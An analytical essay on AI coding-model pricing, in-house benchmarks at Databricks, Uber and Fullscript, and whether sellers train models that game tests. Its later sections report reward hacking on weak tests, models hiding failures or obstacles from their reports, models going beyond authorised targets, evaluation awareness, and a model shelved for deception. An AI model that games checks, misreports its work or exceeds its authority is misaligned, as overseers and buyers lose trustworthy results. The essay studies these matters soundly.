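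That calculation is doubtful for coding. It relies on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest puzzles, and scores on those are weak evidence of how well a model can repair a large program over many steps. The list of closed models that supposedly had better and cheaper open rivals includes Claude Sonnet 4, a favourite among programmers at the time. It seems more likely that the benchmark missed something than that so many programmers overlooked a better and cheaper model. A puzzle score could easily miss the kind of hidden failures that SpecBench later found.

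Other evidence suggests that customers stayed with their models out of habit. Nagle and Yue note that customers could have made some of the same savings by switching to a better and cheaper closed model, and distrust of open models can't explain why they didn't. Among companies that used Microsoft's cloud service in 2025, more than half used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. Any of these companies that never tried a second model couldn't know that its first was better.

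Switching also takes effort. Taboga says a company would have to redo the prompts it tuned for its old model, along with tool connections, access permissions and internal tests. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier they can audit and hold liable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Nagle and Yue met organisations whose rules rested on the mistaken belief that a foreign model could send their data abroad even when it ran on their own computers.

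The same fact often fits both explanations. After Claude 4 came out at about the same price as Claude 3.7, many customers kept using the older model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differed in ways benchmarks don't capture. It could just as well mean that these customers hadn't got around to changing their settings.

Surveys can't easily settle the question. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys of companies by Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. Both venture capital firms have invested in OpenRouter, so they have a stake in how people see this market. Answers to even a neutral survey would be hard to trust, because an executive will more readily say that a model is better than admit that the company never tested another.

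In 2026, buyers moved so much work to new sellers within six months that it is evidence against the strongest version of the view that habit keeps them with the same seller. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But use of the American closed models kept growing, so most customers may have left their existing work where it was and sent only new work to cheaper models, as they would if switching were difficult. The Chinese models had also improved, so even buyers who cared only about quality had more reason to use them than a year before.

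### Data that could separate the two

New customers have no old prompts to rewrite, so if they pay for closed models as often as existing customers who do the same kind of work, switching costs can't explain much of the premium. OpenRouter has the account records to make this comparison, although new customers may still bring habits and company rules from elsewhere.

Outages would also help show whether buyers need the expensive models they pay for. When an expensive model goes offline for a few days, its customers have to try another. If they go back as soon as it returns, they probably think it is worth the money. If many stay with a cheaper substitute, they had been paying for a model they could have done without. The effect of security rules should show up when a company approves an open model it had banned, provided the model and its price stay the same.

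None of this would show whether buyers recognise correct code, because a customer might return to an expensive model for its speed or its more confident-sounding messages. The most useful test would be to measure the hidden defects of models with similar prices and visible scores, using held-out tests on real projects, and then check whether the models with fewer defects gain customers over the following months. Buyers who could see only the scores would choose among these models without regard to the defects. If the better models gained customers slowly, over a year or so, that would suggest that buyers learn from the bugs they find.

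## How Databricks and Uber chose cheaper coding models

Some buyers test coding models themselves instead of waiting to see which ones produce bugs. In 2026, Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and the ride-hailing company Uber tested models on their own code and moved some work to cheaper ones. Their experience bears on the fourth condition, that neither reputation nor buyers' own testing corrects the choice.

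### Bills that outran budgets

Uber's technology chief said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, calculates that an engineer using two tools could still spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of Uber's American software engineers.

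Other companies had the same problem. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), a July Associated Press report, quotes a Bain consultant whose large clients' token costs doubled almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Many employees used Claude Opus for everything, even emails, and companies began looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models.

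Orosz talked to developers at 15 businesses for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, and found that about half the businesses were letting their bills rise while they tried to measure the benefits. One online retailer forbids its developers to write code with anything below Opus 4.7, because "a slight error pushed to prod would result in hours of toil". In terms of the earlier example, the retailer thinks a hidden defect costs it so much that model B is the better buy. It also treats a higher price as a sign of quality.

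### Turning merged changes into tests

Databricks wanted to know whether its developers needed the most expensive models, which had been their default. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, July) describes how the company built a benchmark from changes its engineers had merged.

They looked for recent code changes that were written by people, affected only a few parts of the code, and came with good tests. They rewrote each change's description to state the problem and any constraints without hinting at the solution. They then withheld the tests and gave the agent the rest of the code as it was before the change. When the agent reported that it had finished, they put the tests back and ran every test that depended on the files in the original change.

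Scripts and AI produced the candidate tasks, but people checked each one. Some tests were too strict. One required an exact piece of text from a program whose output varies, so the engineers rewrote the test to check the program's behaviour. They made other tests stricter. OpenAI's audit found that SWE-bench Pro lacked this kind of checking.

A few early scores looked suspiciously high. The engineers found from the agents' logs that the original solution was still in the repository's history, where any agent with a command line could find it. They disconnected the working copy from the repository during each run. Because the code is private, the agents couldn't find the solution on the public web either.

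Gaba and colleagues also refused to let a language model grade the work, because in their experience this "rewards sounding right over being right".

### The cost of a completed task

The open-weight model GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task, at $2.09. Sonnet also completed fewer tasks than Opus.

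Dividing these costs by the pass rates gives the cost per completed task. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* puts GLM 5.2 in a top group with pass rates of 82% to 90%, so its cost per completed task is also a range.

| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $1.28 | 82–90% | $1.42–$1.56 |
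| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.94 | 87% | $2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.09 | 81% | $2.58 |

A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 to save money would pay about 16% more for each completed task, and its developers would have more failures to clean up.

The harness mattered at least as much as the model. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 cost 2.08 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, a simple open-source harness, and that its pass rate was 87% in Claude Code and 85% in Pi. If the $1.94 per task was measured in Claude Code, as the matching 87% suggests, Opus cost about $0.93 per task in Pi, or $1.10 per completed task, which is less than GLM 5.2 cost. Databricks could then have saved more by keeping Opus and changing the harness.

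The six-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is less certain than the costs. Gaba and colleagues don't say how many tasks they used. If we treat the two results as separate samples, each model would need nearly 300 tasks to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. A small benchmark can also show a tie when the models really differ.

Databricks acted on the results anyway. Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues say in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* that the company made GLM available to its developers. It also decided to send more routine work to models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. Those models passed only 51% to 60% of the benchmark, so sending them routine work saves money only if they do much better on easy tasks, as Databricks says they do.

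### What Uber measured

*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, August 2026) describes how Uber chooses models for its automated agents. Agents now produce more than 70% of the company's pull requests. For each agent, such as the one that reviews code, Uber builds a benchmark from that agent's real work and compares models on cost per completed task, quality of output and reliability. It picks a model that no other model beats on both cost and quality, and reconsiders the choice when new models come out, which happens every few weeks.

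Uber tested models for its code reviewer on real pull requests with known bugs, which it graded as easy, medium or hard. It measured each model's precision, the share of its warnings that point to real bugs, and its recall, the share of the real bugs that it finds. If there are 100 bugs and a model gives 80 warnings, of which 60 are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Uber combines the two in a standard score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.67 in this example. A model gets a poor F1 if it warns about everything or hardly ever warns. Uber also recorded the cost of each review, the delay, the timeouts and the useless comments.

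When Uber switched models for code review, the F1 score rose and the cost per pull request fell sharply. According to prices from Uber's chart in a later issue of Orosz's *The Pulse*, the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, while leading closed models cost between $0.50 and $2.50.

This benchmark comes closer to measuring hidden defects than passing tests do, since at least some of the bugs had presumably escaped the tests when the code was new. But it can include only bugs that somebody found. It also measures how well a model reviews code, which may not reflect how well it writes code. Uber has a second benchmark for coding and other work that uses thousands of its own pull requests.

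Medisetty held the model fixed when calculating Uber's best-known figure, a 52% fall in the cost per session, and a 34% fall in the cost per 1,000 requests, so neither reflects a switch to a cheaper model. Both falls are measured from a peak, and the session data only begin at the end of May. Orosz thinks the move to open models was probably the biggest saving. That move may have helped to keep Uber's total bill roughly stable after April while use grew rapidly.

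The savings come from cutting waste in the harness. One change involved text that the model has already processed, which costs a tenth of the normal price for as long as the provider stores it. The storage used to expire after five minutes, and engineers often paused for longer than that. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Over five turns with ten-minute pauses between them, five-minute storage costs 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times the normal price of processing the text once, while one-hour storage costs 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 times. Uber switched its interactive sessions to one-hour storage and saved money without changing what the model reads.

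Uber also saved money in ways that could affect its code. It lowered the default reasoning effort to medium, began compressing conversations at 400,000 tokens and gave delegated subtasks to a weaker model. Medisetty says that quality held steady or improved. Uber tracks how often its automated agents' changes are reverted, which would be some evidence for this, but the article doesn't give the rates.

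### AT&T's 2%

AT&T seems to give the figure that Uber leaves out. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reports that AT&T cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. The article is based on an interview that AT&T vice president Mark Austin gave to The Information.

The 56% is a maximum for some tasks, though Orosz's newsletter presents it as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. AT&T has also given other maximums. Its own statement, *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), gives "as much as 90%", and *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports savings of up to 80%. AT&T's developers still use the leading models to generate complex code, and use cheaper ones for lighter work such as summarising submitted code. Some of the saving on "coding" may therefore come from work that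 produces no code.

Austin told Fierce Network, in *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*, that AT&T scores its choice of model on "thousands of benchmark tasks", but he didn't say what the tasks were or who graded them. The 2% is most likely a drop in a benchmark score rather than a count of faults in finished software. Developers would notice and repair two more failed tests in every 100 tasks, but two more hidden defects could cost far more than the cheaper model saves.

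Such percentages also depend heavily on the tasks. LiteLLM, which makes the routing software that AT&T uses, compared its router with sending every prompt to Claude Opus 5. The router kept 97.1% of the quality on a set of 220 prompts and 87.3% on a set of 8,399, where it also saved more money. The quality loss on the larger set was more than four times what a buyer would expect from the first result alone.

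### Matching models to tasks

Routing means that software chooses a model for each piece of work. *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, describes Smart Routing, a router that Databricks sells. A small, fast model labels the developer's request, for example by the part of the system it affects and whether the fix looks confined to one place. The router starts from a medium-sized model and uses the labels to move up to a stronger model or down to a cheaper one. It keeps that choice for the whole session, because a new model would have to reread the conversation at full price.

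On Databricks' own benchmark, the router did better than any single model and cost 35% less per task than Opus 5. Mathur and colleagues admit that benchmark tasks are unusually well defined. A real session often begins with a vague complaint, and by the fourth message the developer may be working on something else, but the router has already chosen a model.

A router can also save money even if it judges difficulty poorly. If it sends half the work to a cheap model at random, the bill falls and many easy tasks still succeed. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* checked for this with a control that used the same mix of models but shuffled them among the tasks. The LiteLLM router that uses the meaning of a request beat the control, but the one that uses fixed rules for complexity did not. A company that reports a large saving and a small loss of quality should be able to show that its router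 beats such a control.

Databricks has a commercial interest in these findings. It concluded from its benchmark that only a mix of models gives the best results, which is a good argument for buying a router. Databricks' *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026) show that the company extended its router, still in beta, to outside models for coding agents in November. Nobody outside the company can rerun the benchmark, because the code is private. But Databricks also paid these bills itself, so it would have lost money by misjudging which models worked.

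### What private tests still miss

A sealed repository and carefully checked tests give a buyer a much better estimate of *v*, the share of work that passes, for the buyer's own kind of task than a public benchmark can.

The estimate of *q*, the share that is correct, improves less. Databricks' engineers wrote most of the tests for their own solutions, and a new solution can fail in places they had no reason to check. The benchmark also has nobody reviewing patches as a maintainer would, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

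A small difference in hidden defects could outweigh the saving. GLM 5.2 saves $0.66 per task compared with Opus 4.8, or $66 per 100 tasks. If GLM left five more hidden defects in those 100 tasks, Databricks would lose money once the average defect cost more than about $13, which pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time. There is no evidence that GLM leaves more hidden defects, but five in 100 is about the difference that SWE-Gate found between GPT-5.5 and a cheaper model, and Databricks could not detect such a difference from its pass rates.

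Tests that miss some improvements can also hurt a seller that improves its model. Wendell and colleagues report that Stripe, a payments company, tested Opus 4.7, found no meaningful improvement over Opus 4.6 at a higher cost, and didn't offer it to its developers. That decision was sensible if Stripe's test was good. But if Opus 4.7 had been better only in ways the test missed, Anthropic would still have lost the sale.

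Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a benchmark designed more carefully to catch hidden defects. Fullscript makes health software, and the code being tested interprets patients' laboratory results. The 36 tasks come from the company's own history, and a change that breaks a clinical safety rule scores zero for quality even if it passes all its tests. Some tasks contain a deliberate trap, such as a requirement that affects several parts of the program, where ordinary unit tests would not catch a violation.

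Those traps revealed most of the differences between models. All three Claude models in the first comparison solved every task in one routine group, but of the four tasks that changed data formats, Opus 4.8 solved two and Haiku 4.5 solved none. Typical work is mostly easy, so a benchmark of typical work is likely to show a tie between a strong model and a weaker one. Databricks chose typical tasks and says it is adding harder ones.

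Fullscript's results are also a reason not to move every job to the same cheap model. In a later comparison, the open model Qwen3 Coder Next solved slightly more tasks than Haiku 4.5 overall but failed all five code reviews, while Sonnet 4.6 passed all five. A company that uses one weak model to both write and review code might save money on both jobs, but the model might miss the same defect in review that it missed when writing the code.

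### Who can afford to test

A good private benchmark takes more work than running a few tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 21 of Fullscript's tasks in one comparison and 26 in another with a different setup. Fullscript says the noise in single runs is larger than the gaps between models. In *Which frontier AI models are actually worth paying for?* (2026), Faros AI compared three models on 30 of its own pull requests and concluded that it couldn't detect quality differences below about 15 points. Faros AI sells software for such comparisons, so it has little reason to make them sound difficult.

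Even cost estimates can be wrong. Faros AI first put GPT-5.6 Sol at $8.32 per task, making it the most expensive of the three. Faros AI had counted cached text twice because providers report it differently. The correct figure was $1.14, less than a third of Claude Fable 5's cost.

Most of the expense of a test is engineers' time, since the model fees for 300 tasks are only about $600 per model at Databricks' prices. If each task takes an hour to prepare and check, 300 tasks keep one engineer busy for seven or eight weeks, and the benchmark needs new tasks as the code changes. At a saving of $0.66 per task, a company that runs 1,000 tasks every working day saves about $170,000 a year, which is enough to repay that effort. A company that runs ten a day saves about $1,700, which is not.

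*How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) describes how companies choose without a benchmark. Those with fewer than about 60 engineers typically try a tool for two weeks and keep it if the developers like it. Larger ones look at security, existing suppliers and the budget. One company of 500 people bought Microsoft's coding assistant, whose default model was ten months old, largely because it was already a Microsoft customer. Another relies partly on recommendations from friends at other firms and on online discussion.

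Two surveys indicate that quality tests aren't always decisive. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that 65% preferred established suppliers when they had the option, citing trust, integration and easier purchasing. The survey comes from an investor in OpenAI. VentureBeat's *GitHub leads the enterprise, Claude leads the pack* surveyed 86 engineering teams and found that compliance rules kept many large companies from using the fastest tools.

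These studies describe how buyers choose models but don't count the defects that followed. Nobody seems to have compared hidden defects at companies that test models with those at companies that don't. A two-week trial may even catch problems that Databricks' tests miss, such as code that is tedious to read, because developers look at the work.

Buyers who don't test models don't always end up with the cheapest one. At Databricks before the benchmark, and at many of the companies in the Associated Press report, people used the most expensive model, paying for ability that many tasks didn't need. Companies make a different mistake when a manager who has seen the bill orders a switch to a cheaper model and nobody checks the results.

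Small companies can use the results of large ones, but models that tied at Databricks may not tie elsewhere. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, ran its own tests, in which Opus 4.8 completed 50 of 63 runs and GLM 5.2 completed 42. The difference could be due to chance, or it could mean that a company whose website runs on Rails would complete about one fewer task in every eight if it followed Databricks' example.

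## What sellers train for, disclose and hold back

The second part of the question is whether buyers' choices change what sellers train for and release. AI companies publish little about their training, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers and what the companies choose to announce.

### How a model learns from test results

Coding models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning on tasks with automated tests. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program runs the tests on each attempt, awarding one point for a pass and none for a failure. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This process is repeated over many thousands of tasks, usually without anyone reading the code.

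Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the postage function, and each attempt scores 1 point if it passes tests for 1, 2 and 5 kg and 0 otherwise. Two attempts apply the rule, two store the three answers and four fail. The average is 0.5, so training reinforces the rule and the stored answers equally, since both score 0.5 above average. If the developers add a 3 kg test, the attempts with stored answers fail and the average drops to 0.25. The rule now scores 0.75 above average and the stored answers 0.25 below, so training discourages storing answers.

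Training does the most damage when tasks are hard and tests are weak. If one attempt in eight passes by using a shortcut and the other seven are honest attempts that fail, training reinforces only the shortcut. Weak tests also reward unintentional mistakes. For example, if no test includes a heavy parcel, a shipping-cost function that omits the heavy-parcel surcharge gets the same score as a complete one.

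Models don't always learn to cheat quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checks. Two small Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these checks very slowly, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests were poor.

The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, and after the same training, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the checks and Qwen fewer than 5%. Commercial models are much more capable than these two and may find exploits sooner.

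### Rajan's audit of the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests for coding tasks accept wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and had two more rounds to learn from its failures. The tests for 14 tasks (28.5%) accepted at least one wrong patch. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

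SWE-bench Verified is mainly a benchmark, but Rajan found a similar rate in R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Claude made one attempt per task, and 4 of the 16 usable tasks accepted the wrong patch.

Rajan also compared the scores of 134 models and agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for how difficult human developers had rated each task, Rajan found that they scored 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. Rajan takes this as a sign that models do produce wrong code that passes. But Rajan didn't check whether the submitted patches for the weak tasks were wrong, and there are other explanations for the gap.

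The weak tasks may simply have been easier. The gap was 25.64 points before the adjustment for difficulty. Adjusting with rough human ratings removed almost half of it, and better ratings might remove more. The method may also have selected easy tasks, because Claude had to understand the code well enough to write a patch that passed, and other models probably found those tasks easier too. Some of the other 35 tasks may have had overly strict tests that rejected correct patches, which would lower scores on those tasks.

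Rajan's margin of error of about 2.3 points is also too small. It assumes the 134 submissions are independent, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the standard deviation of pass rates across tasks is 30 points, a comparison of 14 tasks with 35 has a margin of about 19 points, however many models are tested. The choice of tasks could then explain the 14-point gap. The finding that some tests accept wrong patches doesn't depend on this comparison.

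Weak tests can be cheap to repair. Rajan had an AI write extra tests for 11 flawed tasks, and an AI judge approved the result for ten of them. But when Rajan checked a new batch of tests against the developers' correct solutions, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct code, so training on them would have penalized good work. After the program discarded the bad tests and tried again, it repaired nine of the 11 tasks for $3.60 in model fees. A seller would also need people to check the repairs, but this suggests that sellers could fairly cheaply remove some of the cost advantage that apparent success has over correct work.

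### Training, published scores or price

Price competition is only one possible reason for a model to game its tests. Automated tests cost far less than a developer's review, so even a seller with no rivals might train on them. A seller might also train for a high headline score to impress customers and investors, whatever price it charges. Price competition is a cause only if pressure from cheaper rivals leads the seller to spend less on correctness or more on appearances.

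The effect of training is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can change the tests and keep everything else the same. Rajan cites an experiment in which two identical seven-billion-parameter models had a 35% gap in reward after training with different checking programs. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero also suggests that training has an effect. Neither result depends on price competition.

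One could detect the effect of published scores by checking whether a model improves more on an advertised benchmark than on a private one of the same kind. Sellers do pay attention to the published figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed a coding score in its GPT-6 Astra announcement from 57.7% to 57.9% after the launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune that the technical documentation gave hardly any details of one internal test, not even the number of questions. This evidence does not prove that OpenAI trained the model for the benchmark.

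To show that price competition causes hidden defects, a study would have to find that a seller cut its spending on training tests or quality checks when rivals became cheaper, and that its next model had more hidden defects. OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after launch, so the cut can't have affected how it trained the model. Comparing hidden defects in Luna and its successor would be more useful.

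GPT-6.2, released in November, allows a rough comparison. According to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the Astra version costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, while the price of the smaller Sol version didn't change. Both left known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had. If Astra's price cut were the cause, one would not expect the same problem in Sol. But the two models probably share much of their training, and OpenAI compared both with the old Astra instead of comparing Sol with its own predecessor.

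Price could also affect training more indirectly. Buyers compare the cost per task, which gives sellers a reason to train models to use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. A model trained to be brief might skip a check or leave a problem out of its final message. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a length penalty, and comparing the hidden defects in their code. The effect is only a guess for now, and none of the evidence here shows that price causes gaming.

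### What OpenAI advertised with its price cut

OpenAI announced the price cuts for Luna and Terra in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The only benchmark named there is Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, on which OpenAI says Luna beats Anthropic's Fable 5 at nearly 99% lower cost per task. OpenAI also says Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at almost nine times the speed and about 6% of the cost per task, although customers still pay by the token.

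The text contains no coding score and no figure for hidden defects, maintainability or gaming. OpenAI mostly leaves customers to define and measure quality themselves, though it tells them to consider the cost of errors. It also suggests using Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to write the code, test it and evaluate the results. Luna, the cheap model, would then have to catch its own mistakes, and the agents in FeatureArc were almost useless at catching theirs.

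In the announcement, OpenAI also reports two recent savings, a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency. If they are separate, together they lower costs by roughly 30%, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. OpenAI also credits years of other improvements, so these figures don't show whether its margin on Luna shrank.

A price announcement is weak evidence of what a company discloses about safety, because companies publish safety results elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' capabilities and risks, covers Sol, Terra and Luna. In September, OpenAI also used good behaviour as a selling point. Its *GPT-6 Astra* calls the new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", where "aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend. OpenAI had tested whether the model would go beyond its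 authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI evidently thought some customers would care about this.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

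OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of faults that don't show in a price or a benchmark score. This is the best evidence that sellers won't release a product just because it looks good.

Customers' demand for correct code may have had little to do with the decision. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors. Code that leaves out the postage surcharge poses no such threat to the model's maker, so we can infer less from the decision about ordinary hidden defects.

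Sellers have another reason to care about those defects, because they use their own models. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs its models, so faults in that code would affect OpenAI itself. Rajan also cites Anthropic research that linked gaming tests in training to sabotage and other bad behaviour. A company that wants to trust its own agents therefore has a reason to fix its training tests, even if no customer would notice.

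Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and disclosed that Astra and Sol did worse in two tests of whether they report obstacles. This matters to buyers of code because if a file is missing and the agent invents data to replace it, then reports only that the work is done, a failure looks like a success. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but customers who use another harness may not benefit.

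Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't know which model OpenAI compared it with. Without that model's rate, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's general index, close to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, and cost $4 per task instead of $26.54. But eight minutes after launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback was negative, and thought the model was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that making the models nicer to work with would be a priority for the next releases.

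Users who dislike what they see can complain to a seller quickly. But nobody can discover a hidden defect in eight minutes, so a seller that responds to these complaints may still neglect faults that take a year to appear.

### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on gaming and deception but measure different things. The Anthropic figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The OpenAI results come from its system cards and launch post.

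| Model | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gaming on impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks | About half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | 0%, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Leaving known obstacles out of reports | More often than GPT-6 Astra |

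Only Anthropic's figures are gaming rates for code, and they come from impossible problems, which are a poor guide to ordinary work. They do show that an instruction against gaming reduced it by almost half. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports half as many flags on Codex tasks as for the older model. That ratio is reassuring if the older model rarely misbehaved, but much less so if it often did.

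One company's disclosures are also hard to compare over time. The September card has a section called "Coding Deception", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have one called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra, though it added new results for that model so that readers could compare. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's cards leave out much that Anthropic's include.

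Alignment scores can become targets like any other headline score. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added an explanation of how its tests related to the model's training and warned that the absence of failures in a test doesn't prove reliability. Models can also behave better when they notice they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so a low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring for the newer model.

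None of these figures measures how often a model's work has hidden defects, and few of the hidden defects in SpecBench involved deliberate gaming. A buyer who reads every card will know more about how often a model cheats in certain tests, but not much more about how much of its work is correct.

### Who pays for a hidden defect

When a seller charges by the token, the buyer bears the cost of hidden defects. Sometimes the buyer's customers bear it instead, for example if the postage function overcharges them.

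IDC's *AI Price Wars Miss the Point* (2026) argues that businesses care more about results than about cheap AI. In April, the market research firm said to watch for a move towards charging by transaction, workflow or value. This suggests charging for results was not yet the norm in business software, though some sellers may already have offered it.

Whether paying per accepted result solves the problem depends on how buyers decide what to accept. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example cost their makers $1 and $2 per task to run, and buyers pay $3 for each change that passes the visible tests. In 100 tasks, each model passes 95 times, but A leaves 35 hidden defects and B leaves 10. Buyers eventually find half of these defects. The table shows each maker's profit under different contracts.

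| Contract, per 100 tasks | Profit on A | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for each accepted change | $185 | $85 |
| The same, with a refund for each defect found | $132.50 | $70 |
| The same, with $10 compensation for each defect found instead of a refund | $10 | $35 |

Payment on acceptance makes the worse model more profitable, because it costs less to run and its work passes just as often. A money-back guarantee narrows the profit gap but doesn't close it, since a $3 refund is much less than the damage from a defect. Only compensation for that damage makes B, the better model, more profitable to sell, but it exposes the seller to the same disputes over blame as any software warranty.

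Independent certification could help buyers without such a contract. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests by two outside evaluators, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI lists those tests under alignment and monitoring. Certification that covers hidden defects would require held-out tests or expert review of the code itself, repeated for each new model.
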